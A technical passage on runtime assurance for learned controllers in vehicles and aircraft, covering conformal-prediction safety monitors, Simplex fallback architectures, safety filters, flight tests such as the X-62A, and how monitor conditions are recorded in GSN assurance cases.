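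In their position paper on the underwater vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues note that murky water can make the detector miss an obstacle, report a false one or output a meaningless distance. They propose one joint probability model for all assumptions that involve the same component. Handling fog this way would require a model that covers both sensors, and enough foggy data to fit it.

### Conformal prediction

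Conformal prediction avoids modelling these probabilities by comparing a new case with a set of past ones. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) use it in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* to warn test pilots when a manoeuvre is about to exceed a sideways acceleration limit. They simulated aircraft with varying characteristics until they had 50 unsafe flights. A simple model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. The predicted state gets a low score if it resembles states from unsafe flights more than states from safe ones.

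Suppose the pilots accept a miss rate of 10%. The monitor sorts the 50 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 46th as its alarm threshold. If the next unsafe flight comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the order. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 46/51, or 90.2%. In general, for $N$ past scores,

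$$\Pr\big(s_{N+1} \le s_{(k)}\big) \ge \frac{k}{N+1}$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest past score. This coverage promise requires no knowledge of the aircraft or of how the scores are distributed. It requires only that the scores be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. In tests on 500 simulated flights for each of ten monitors, the measured miss rates stayed below the chosen limits.

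The number of unsafe flights in the data limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. With 50, the lowest is 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a thousand would take at least 999 unsafe flights, which is practical in a simulator but not in the air. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, since a monitor that always raises an alarm would satisfy it.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future flights, so an unlucky set can produce a worse monitor. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter guarantee that holds for the actual calibration set with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence and 1,000 runs, engineers must aim for a miss rate 3.9 percentage points below the one they promise. With 50 runs the reduction is 17 points, so they cannot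 promise a 10% miss rate.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on which moments its guarantee covers. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety conditions from small overhead images generated from 8.8-second recordings of Waymo's driving. With a 90% guarantee for one randomly chosen moment, the monitor certified a particular condition as safe 32.6% of the time. With a 90% guarantee for every moment in the recording, this fell to 4.3%, although the condition in fact held 62% of the time. The weaker guarantee allowed some mistakes, and 8.6% of its certificates were wrong. The stronger one produced no wrong certificates in the test, but a car relying on it would have no certificate almost all the time.

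In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) combine ordinary calibration with conformal prediction. Their networks use recent camera images to estimate the chance that a system will be safe some steps later, without a model of its motion or a safety proof. For one network predicting 90 steps ahead on a small physical racing car, calibration reduced the expected error from 0.280 to 0.075. They then group similar predictions and calculate an error margin for each group that should contain the group's average error 95% of the time. On their three systems, the margins did so 96% to 98.5% of the time.

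The margins apply to averages over groups, so an individual prediction can still be badly wrong. For the simulated racing car, the calibrated probabilities 180 steps ahead had small expected errors, but when the networks made yes-or-no predictions, even the best of them classified 34% of the unsafe cases as safe.

### When the conditions change

If the next flight takes place in weather that the simulator never produced, its score is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Mao and colleagues tested a safety classifier on unfamiliar images. It misclassified 0.42% of unsafe cases as safe on normal images from the simulated racing car, and 52.78% on distorted images from their own forecasting network.

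They reduced the figure to 7.07% by adjusting the classifier during operation. The method makes altered copies of each image, such as by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the classifier to give them all the same confident answer. This needs no labels, but nothing ensures that the answer is right. Mao and colleagues expect the error margins to widen in unfamiliar situations, but each group's margin is fixed before deployment, so an overconfident prediction gets its group's existing margin.

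Another remedy is to plan for a limited amount of change. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) enlarges the safety margin to cover every distribution of runs within a chosen distance of the calibration runs. In an experiment with an 80% coverage target, only the enlarged margin reached it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) continues this approach. Engineers still have to choose in advance how much change to allow for, as they do with a bound on sensor errors.

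Adaptive methods instead change the margin during operation in response to observed errors. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that existing versions respond to whether a violation occurred, not how severe it was, and gives more weight to severe errors. But because adaptive methods adjust only after an error happens, they help little if the first error is a collision.

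In a closed loop, calibration can itself change the conditions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an extreme example in which a machine must keep its position above zero, but its model has the direction of the controls wrong, so a command to move up makes it move down. During calibration, the controller always commands a gentle move down, so the machine moves up and every run is safe. Engineers measure the model's error in these runs and add a margin that covers the error in 90% of them. To satisfy the margin, the new controller commands a strong move up, and the machine falls below zero in every run. The calibration was correct for the old controller, but the new controller's errors always exceed the margin.

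Their remedy is to change the margin gradually and collect new data after each change. If $r_j$ is the current margin and $q_j$ is the error bound measured with it, the next margin has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

where $\kappa$ limits how much the model's error can grow when the margin changes. With $\kappa = 0.2$, a current margin of 1 and a measured bound of 0.8, the next margin is 0.833 rather than 0.8. The extra 0.033 covers the effect of the change itself. The method needs a reliable value for $\kappa$, and the calculated value grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins settle close to a stable value only if $\kappa$ is below one third.

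A monitor that triggers a fallback also changes the behavior of the system it monitors. If engineers calibrated the monitor on runs without a fallback, the calibrated miss rate still applies up to the first alarm, because nothing has intervened before then. It may not apply after the fallback has acted and the learned controller resumes, because the machine may be in states that no calibration run reached.

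## How an alarm hands control to a fallback in time

The standard design for handing control from a learned controller to a fallback is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while it runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has four parts:

- The learned controller performs well and is normally in charge, but nobody has proved it safe.
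- The fallback controller is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor checks in every control cycle whether the fallback could still keep the system safe.
- The switch passes one controller's command to the machine.

The safety proof covers the fallback, the monitor and the switch, but not the learned controller, so the guarantee depends on switching early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe.

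### Three sets of states, and an alarm at 48 metres

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates states that are acceptable now from states that the fallback can rescue. With the monitor included, there are three sets, each inside the one before:

- The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety property at this moment. For a car approaching an obstacle, that is any distance above zero.
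- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from now on. A car one metre from an obstacle at 20 metres per second is in the safe set but not in this one.
- The quiet set contains the states in which the monitor raises no alarm. It has to be smaller than the recoverable set because the car keeps moving while the monitor and switch do their work.

A common way to define the quiet set is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a control cycle lasts.

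Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at $v = 20$ metres per second, and its fallback brakes at $a = 5$ metres per second squared. Detection and switching take $\tau = 0.3$ seconds, and the distance reading can be wrong by $e = 2$ metres. The alarm must come at a distance of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau + e = 40 + 6 + 2 = 48 \text{ m}$$

An alarm set at the edge of the safe set would go off only as the car crashed. An alarm set at the edge of the recoverable set, 40 metres from the obstacle, would still come too late. The car would begin to brake 34 metres from the obstacle and hit it at 7.7 metres per second, or at 8.9 metres per second if the distance reading were also 2 metres too long.

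| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Travelled during delay | Position error | Alarm distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 3 m | 2 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 6 m | 2 m | 48 m |
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | 90 m | 9 m | 2 m | 101 m |
| 20 m/s, slippery road | 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 6 m | 2 m | 88 m |

The 0.3 seconds has to include the wait for the monitor's next check, the computation, the switch itself and the time the brakes need to build up pressure. Monitors that collect evidence over several images are slower. If detection and switching took a full second, the alarm distance at 20 metres per second would rise to 62 metres. The learned controller also still controls the car during the delay. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared throughout the 0.3-second delay, the car needs almost 52 metres instead of 48.

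*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a simulation in which late alarms did not help a car complete more missions. The car received faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area, and made 108 drives with each monitor. Without a monitor, it completed 44% of its missions. A monitor that checked only the current state had a detection rate of 41%, but completion stayed at 44% because the alarm often came too late to save the mission. A monitor that predicted where each command would lead, and rejected faulty ones in advance, raised completion to 73%. A Simplex monitor designed to prevent collisions detected none of the mission faults because its recoverable set concerned only collisions.

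### Working out which states are recoverable

A short formula gives the recoverable set for a braking car, but for an aircraft the set is hard to calculate in advance. One solution is to simulate the fallback from the current state on every cycle. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define a recovery margin

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\;\; \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}$$

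Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state the system would reach from $x$ after $\theta$ seconds under the fallback. The function $h$ measures the distance to the nearest safety limit. The function $h_b$ is at least zero inside a smaller set where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. If $h_I$ is at least zero, the fallback stays within the limits for $T$ seconds and ends up in that smaller set, so the current state is recoverable. With braking as the fallback, the simulated car stops 5 metres before the obstacle if it starts 45 metres away, and 2 metres past it if it starts 38 metres away.

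Simulating one path assumes that the model and the measured state are exact. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead computes a set of reachable states for the vehicle and switches to the fallback if that set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

Engineers disagree about how much of the fallback mechanism they have to verify beforehand. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires proof for the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. Another allows an unverified fallback, but checks its planned path while the system runs and keeps the last path that passed. If no new path passes, the system follows the stored one. This avoids having to prove that the fallback is safe in general, but the stored path is safe only as long as the surroundings change as predicted.

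### The Collins taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a complete system of this kind, which the avionics company Collins Aerospace built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Deep Taxi steers an aircraft with a camera and a neural network, as in the earlier taxiing example. The added safety system must keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily. Its layout follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft with complex software.

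Three monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection | GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | Neither of the others is available |

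The order makes sense because errors accumulate. A constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second puts the GPS estimate 2 metres off after 20 seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.02 metres per second squared puts the inertial estimate 4 metres off in the same time. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

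A monitor selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it braked now. An aircraft that is still well placed can therefore receive a SLOW or HALT command because its predicted stopping point is too far to the side. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors' confidence time to rise, which avoids some unnecessary halts.

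The team wrote formal specifications for the selector and the contingency manager, then used them to generate both components and proofs that both are correct. A tool called AGREE checked the contracts between the parts of the system. These proofs cover the decision logic but not the accuracy of the GPS or the camera.

The team deliberately trained the network badly to create defects. One version was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety when the network is defective. The demonstration supports that conclusion for networks with poor training data, but a few runs cannot show how often the system would miss a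 violation or stop unnecessarily.

Cofer also raises the possible objection that the monitors and the fallback might be no easier to verify than the network. In this case they probably are easier, because the monitors use conventional algorithms and only have to detect that the aircraft is straying too far, which is a coarser task than steering along the line.

### Correcting one command instead of switching

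A full switch discards everything the learned controller wants to do. A safety filter changes only the unsafe part, by choosing the permitted command closest to the requested one:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u_{\text{des}} - u\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha\big(h(x)\big) \ge 0$$

The learned controller outputs $u_{\text{des}}$, and the machine receives $u_{\text{act}}$. The constraint is the barrier condition from the satellite example, which prevents the safety margin $h$ from falling too fast. If the constraint requires a car to brake at 3 metres per second squared and the learned controller outputs 1, the filter applies 3. A Simplex switch would apply the fallback's full 5.

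In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested such a filter on neural controllers that had learned, without safety constraints, to fly around a spacecraft and inspect it. Small quadrotors in a caged laboratory imitated the spacecraft's motion at reduced scale. When the controller and filter used simulated positions, the filter often intervened to enforce speed limits. The craft flew a slightly tighter orbit and used less fuel, but missed some inspection points.

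The results were less reassuring when the controller and filter used the quadrotor's measured position, which was noisier. The controller drifted towards a laboratory wall, which the filter had no constraint for, and a second filter, based on the quadrotor's own motion, had to prevent a collision. In another test, a conventional controller steered straight for the inspected spacecraft. The first filter prevented a full collision, but the craft crossed the 10-metre limit (about 15 centimetres at laboratory scale) and settled around it. Dunlap and colleagues recommend filters that allow for disturbances.

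Singletary and colleagues use a third method, which blends the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h_I\}}$$

The fallback's command is $u_b$, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly it takes over. At the edge of the recoverable set, $h_I$ is zero and the fallback has full control. Where $\beta h_I$ is 0.7, the fallback's command and the requested command each contribute about half. Far inside the set, the requested command passes almost unchanged.

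The method, called Guardrails, was tested on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the learned controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test points, the jet stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. The measured acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's actuators were more complex than those in the model. Near the altitude limits, the jet also bounced gently as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. A stronger fallback would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

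*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that machines with little computing power should switch to a fallback. Filters can make commands chatter (change back and forth rapidly), and blended controllers are hard to certify. The choice also depends on what designers can prove. A switch needs a fallback that works from every recoverable state, while a filter needs an accurate model of how each command affects safety.

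Correcting a learned controller's commands can also hide its weaknesses. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of learned drone controllers, a safety shield reduced one controller's crash rate from 72.2% to 22.2% of test missions, although more missions ran out of time. With the shield, all six controllers completed between 42.8% and 52.2% of their missions. These rates are similar, which might mean that they depended mostly on the shield rather than on the learned controllers. A planned experiment will test this by replacing the learned controller with a simple rule that flies straight to the next waypoint.

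### Learned controllers in full-size aircraft

After the taxiing demonstration, the Collins team turned to collision avoidance in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. A selector predicts how both routes would unfold, checks whether each keeps the aircraft far enough apart, and chooses one. The test cases included a deliberately defective network and a moving area of bad weather. Separately, a verification tool found that the collision-avoidance network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. The selector protects against this kind of error because it judges the resulting route, regardless of what produced it.

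The longest series of flights has been on the X-62A. The Air Current reports that the jet monitors more than 200 limits. When it approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Chief test pilot Bill Gray said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The aircraft's momentum causes this delay, and the trip limits have to allow for it.

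Learned controllers first flew the jet in late 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, reported no major problems but some differences from simulation. In later mock dogfights, the jet and its opponent came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In autumn 2025, at least five learned controllers took turns evading simulated missiles over about half a dozen flights. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over if a controller exceeded its safety parameters. While attempting a left turn, one controller banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. DefenseScoop reported that a learned controller flew 27 practice intercepts in eight flights in April 2026.

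These flights are evidence for the safety trips and the pilots together. An uncrewed aircraft would need another way to continue after the trip stabilised it.

### Giving control back

The original Simplex architecture had no rule for returning control to the learned controller, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Returning control as soon as the alarm clears can cause rapid switching. Suppose the alarm in the earlier car example goes off at 48 metres, but the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds instead of the 0.3 allowed for. The quicker response saves 4 metres, and the alarm clears once the car has slowed to 13.3 metres per second. If the learned controller then speeds the car up, the alarm returns almost at once.

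Engineers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for removing it. If the car must have 3 metres more than the alarm distance before control returns, the fallback keeps control until the car has slowed to 3.3 metres per second. Another rule returns control only if the system will stay safe for the next two time steps whatever the learned controller does. *Neural Simplex Architecture* describes this rule as too cautious because it ignores how the learned controller actually behaves.

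A margin does not help if the cause of the alarm is still there. A network that steers badly in afternoon light will still steer badly after the aircraft slows down. The Collins system therefore has a fourth monitor, which checks whether the current camera images resemble the training data. The system uses this check to decide whether to resume after a SLOW or HALT command.

### When the fallback has the same fault

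A fallback that needs the same sensor as the learned controller may fail with it. If fog blocks a car's camera view, a fallback that pulls over cannot find the lane markings. Braking in the lane needs no camera, but the car may be hit from behind. In ACAS Xu, the fallback lookup table receives the same measurements as the neural network it takes over from, so a sensor fault may affect both.

Sensor faults can also delay the alarm. The 48-metre rule allows for a 2-metre error. If a damaged camera overestimates the distance by 15 metres, its reading falls to 48 metres only when the car is 33 metres from the obstacle, which is less than the 40 metres it needs to stop.

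In the Collins system, the vision monitor shares a camera with the network, so glare could cause errors in both, but the GPS and inertial monitors do not depend on the camera.

Shared software can also be a weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the fallback or the monitor, the guarantee no longer holds. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes two further layers of protection in a planned flight test of a neural controller. The safety filter sends a fault signal if it can no longer provide protection, and a human safety pilot can take over at any time.

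### Machines that cannot stop

A car can brake to a standstill and a quadrotor can hover, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre that leads to a state it can maintain. For example, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter jets rolls the wings level and pulls up. As *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes, this system contains no neural network, and the controller it supervises is a human pilot.

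For Guardrails, the fallback is a level 180-degree turn away from the forbidden airspace. At speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, the turn has a radius of

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary gets closer until it has turned through 90 degrees, which uses up one radius. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, that is about 2.4 kilometres. A 75-degree bank reduces it to 1.1 kilometres but subjects the pilot to 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit in the tests. The aircraft also needs time to roll into the turn, and each second of delay adds another 200 metres.

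The accuracy of the recoverable set depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. The Guardrails model left out changes in airspeed, and in some of the tests the jet lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

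## How conditions and monitor outputs are recorded in an assurance case

Engineers write an assurance case to explain why a proof, a monitor and a fallback are enough to make a system safe, so that someone outside the design team, such as a certification authority, can check their reasoning. If they record a proof's condition carelessly, a later reader may think the proof is unconditional.

Many teams draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements:

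- A goal is a claim.
- A strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one.
- A solution refers to evidence, such as a proof file or a test report.
- Context defines a term or limits the scope of a claim.
- An assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.
- A justification gives the authors' reason for a choice.

Arrows connect each goal to the goals or evidence beneath it and mean that the goal is true if everything beneath it is sound. The people who write the assurance case only assert this, and the working group warns that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

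### Keeping the condition in the claim

The easy mistake is to write "the network gives an acceptable advisory" in a goal and attach a proof file to it. A reader would assume that the proof covers every input. To keep the condition $C$ visible, engineers can write three goals:

1. Whenever $C$ holds, the network's output is acceptable. The evidence is the proof.
2. The network is in control only while $C$ holds. The evidence is the design of the monitor and switch, with tests of both.
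3. Whenever $C$ fails, the fallback keeps the system safe. The evidence is the fallback's own proof or tests.

If $C$ is monitored, it has to be a goal, because GSN allows supporting evidence, such as the monitor's output, only beneath goals. If nobody monitors $C$, attaching it to the claim as an assumption is the right choice.

In GSN, an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to. If engineers attach "there is only one intruder" to a goal near the bottom of the diagram, someone who reads only the top goal sees an unrestricted claim, and so can another team that reuses the claim in its own argument. The GSN standard therefore requires the published summary of each part of an argument to list all the assumptions that apply to its goals.

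GSN also has symbols for defeaters, which express doubts about parts of an argument. A dashed arrow leads from a defeater to the element it challenges, and a cross marks an element that a challenge has defeated. Defeaters can help engineers decide what to monitor. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Conmy go through a safety argument and ask what could undermine each claim during operation. Monitors then have to detect the events they identify.

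### A record for one ACAS Xu box

The smaller version of the ACAS Xu proofs, with 304,000 boxes, covers only an ownship speed of exactly 438 feet per second. An aircraft almost never flies at exactly that speed, so a monitor checking for it would almost always raise an alarm. The example below therefore uses the larger version, in which each box also covers a range of speeds. The example's numbers, file names and version numbers are invented.

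| Field | At 10:42:06, no alarm | At 10:42:07, alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the condition holds, the network's advisory is "strong left", as in the lookup table | Unchanged |
| Condition | Distance 6,000–6,500 feet, direction 27–36 degrees, relative heading 180–189 degrees, own speed 400–450 and intruder's speed 400–450 feet per second, no vertical separation, previous advisory "clear of conflict" | Unchanged |
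| Proof | File box-41207.log, verdict "proved", DeepPoly version 1.4, network version 7, table version 3 | Unchanged |
| Monitor | BOX-CHECK version 2.1, once a second | Unchanged |
| Evidence for the monitor | Test report T-88 | Unchanged |
| Status of the condition | Holds according to the sensors | Broken: own speed is 396 feet per second |
| Conclusion | The network's advisory matches the table | None from this proof |
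| Action on alarm | Use the stored part of the table | Carried out; the table's advisory is "weak left" |
| Unmonitored assumptions | Sensor errors are too small to matter, the table's advisory is right, there is only one intruder, the flight computer calculates the same output as the verified network | Unchanged |

The aircraft has slowed down and entered a neighbouring box, which the tool could not prove. If the tool had proved that box too, the monitor would not have raised an alarm, and that box's record would have applied instead.

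The alarm removes only the record's conclusion about the present moment. The proof about the network is still correct, and the claim is still true because it begins with "if".

An alarm like this is part of the design, so engineers do not have to change the argument afterwards. But if they find from flight data that the network kept control in an unproven box and BOX-CHECK raised no alarm, then the second of the three goals above, that the network is in control only while the condition holds, is false. They should challenge that goal, not the proof file. The working group warns that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the fault is in how the argument uses it.

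Version numbers matter because a proof applies to only one set of network weights. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues) presents software that saves the settings, networks and data used in every run, so engineers can repeat any step. The software also links the results to a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram as evidence.

Nobody could write 36.8 million such records by hand or read them all. GSN has templates with blanks for this purpose, and a program could fill them in from the verification results. Reviewers would then have to check the template and the program, and perhaps a sample of the records.

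### The assurance case for the whole ACAS Xu hybrid

The designers of the ACAS Xu hybrid, which combines neural networks with stored parts of the table, wrote a 120-element assurance case to address the objectives of ARP4754A, a standard for developing aircraft systems. Their notation differs from GSN but has the same basic parts and includes a symbol for defeaters.

One branch of the argument covers robustness, with the claim that engineers have identified and dealt with the situations in which a network may give a wrong advisory. The evidence is the formal check of every box, and the system uses the table wherever a box fails. A correct advisory is therefore defined as one that matches the table.

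The published defeater challenges that choice. Showing that the networks match the tables may not be enough, even though the authorities have already accepted the tables as a standard. Engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour back to individual requirements as they can with ordinary software, and the property they checked may be incomplete. The designers respond by simulating encounters and comparing the hybrid's behaviour with that of the original tables.

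These simulations can reveal differences between the hybrid and the tables, but not a mistake that both share. The case could also record as defeaters the problems that Boniol and colleagues found in these tables and that Jeannin and colleagues found in the airliner version. Comparing the hybrid with the tables would not resolve them. The fixed speeds in the smaller set of boxes would be another defeater.

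Some of the designers later turned parts of the argument into reusable templates. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) based the templates in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* on a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation, and they caution that the final standard may require changes.

### Tests of the monitor, and logs without alarms

An assurance case should include evidence about a monitor from both pre-deployment tests and operation. Before deployment, engineers can deliberately violate the condition and count how often the monitor detects the violation. For BOX-CHECK, they could feed in readings just outside each edge of the box, along with frozen or missing readings. During operation, a log records when alarms occurred and whether the fallback took over.

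A log without alarms does not show that the condition held, because the monitor may have missed violations or may not have been running. To rule out the second possibility, the log has to include every completed check as well as every alarm.

How much a silent log is worth depends on the monitor's detection rate. Suppose the condition fails on a fraction $p$ of flights, the monitor detects a fraction $d$ of these failures, and flights are independent. The probability of no alarms in $n$ flights is then at most

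$$(1-pd)^n$$

After 1,000 flights without an alarm, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that $pd$, the probability that the condition fails on a flight and the monitor detects it, is below about 0.3%. If the monitor detects 90% of failures, the condition fails on fewer than about 0.33% of flights. If it detects 10%, the limit rises to about 3%, and if it detects none, the flights provide no upper limit on the failure rate. Engineers cannot estimate the detection rate $d$ from a log without alarms, so they have to measure it in tests before deployment. The tests have to include failures like those that occur in service, because a monitor that detects frozen sensors well may still miss slow sensor drift.

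There are also changes that the monitor does not check for. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a claim about a robot can lose its support when the robot's hardware, calibration, tools or tasks change, or when the people around it behave differently.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such logs into a running score. They use a simulated car with a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Each claim in the assurance case has a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$, which add up to one. With $r$ good observations and $s$ bad ones,

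$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558 that it performs well enough. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty because the test data might be poor. In operation, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as bad if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.

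Suppose one of ten new frames is bad. Adding the ten frames to the original counts would lower the belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555, a change too small to notice. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief after a violation. The score then reacts quickly, but it is no longer an ordinary probability, so an operator should not read a belief of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the claim is true.

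Herd and colleagues describe an absence of violations as weak evidence that accumulates slowly. But their method gives it too much weight when there are no cones nearby, because it counts those frames as good. Driving along an empty road therefore increases belief in the cone detector. The monitor also needs to know where the cones really are. The simulator provides this information, but a car on a real road would need another source.

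### Claims that wait for evidence

Some claims cannot have complete evidence before deployment. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that marks these claims in the GSN diagram and keeps track of them for the life of the system. It has four main mechanisms:

- **Deferred evidence.** Engineers label a goal whose evidence has to come from operation or from checks after a later change.
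- **Assumption monitors.** A goal carries the identifier of a monitor and the condition it checks, for example a limit on sensor data.
- **Confidence thresholds.** A goal has a confidence score and a minimum, such as 0.95. A second type of monitor tracks the score.
- **Reopened claims.** If an assumption fails or the score drops below the minimum, software reopens the goal. It attaches the log or the response to a failed assumption, and marks a goal with a low score for review.

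In the ACAS Xu example, the goal "the network is in control only while the condition holds" could carry BOX-CHECK's identifier. Each failure to switch away from the network would then reopen the goal. An ordinary alarm followed by a successful switch should not, or the software would reopen the goal on almost every flight. Under the framework, whoever writes the monitored condition makes these choices. A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence score is well calibrated.

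After a software update or repeated alarms, engineers collect the changes, logs, incident reports and reopened goals. They sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide what to do first based on each goal's importance for safety and the estimated work needed to produce new evidence. They may rerun a proof, run a simulation or review the goal by hand. When the new evidence is ready, they close the goal and give it a new version number.

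Abeywickrama and colleagues have carried out only the design-time phase. Their example robot patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation, slowing down at one radiation level and stopping at a higher one. One verification tool showed that the model of the robot's safety controller cannot get stuck. Another tool, PRISM, calculated probabilities such as the chance of completing a mission. When an engineer edits and saves the list of properties for PRISM, an add-on reruns the checks and generates a new GSN argument.

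Engineers add the labels for deferred evidence and monitors by hand after the add-on has generated the argument, so they would need a way to preserve the labels when it generates the next one. The monitors that would reopen claims and the process for handling later changes are future work. Learned components are also future work, so nobody has yet tried the framework on a neural controller.

### What changes during operation, and who may act on it

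Traditional assurance cases are static. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe the usual view that engineers should not update an argument often, because a change after the system enters service means that the argument was invalid from the start. This view is reasonable for an unconditional claim, but a conditional claim allows for its condition to fail, so a monitor alarm does not make the claim wrong. However, if the condition fails far more often than the rest of the argument assumes, the argument was faulty from the start.

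Researchers have proposed several methods for using information from operation. These methods differ in what they update, when they update it and how much they involve people.

Dynamic assurance cases add measurements to the argument. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai develop a numerical measure of how much assurance a system with learned components currently provides. Someone could intervene if the number fell too low during a mission, but they left the measure's use in live updates for later. A companion article, *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020), proposes an architecture for such systems.

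In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai use measurements from operation to revise the estimated risk, and define what it means for those measurements to be consistent with the written argument. They have a preliminary implementation. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues at NASA propose linking the assurance case to the ground control system that people use to monitor and operate a remote vehicle.

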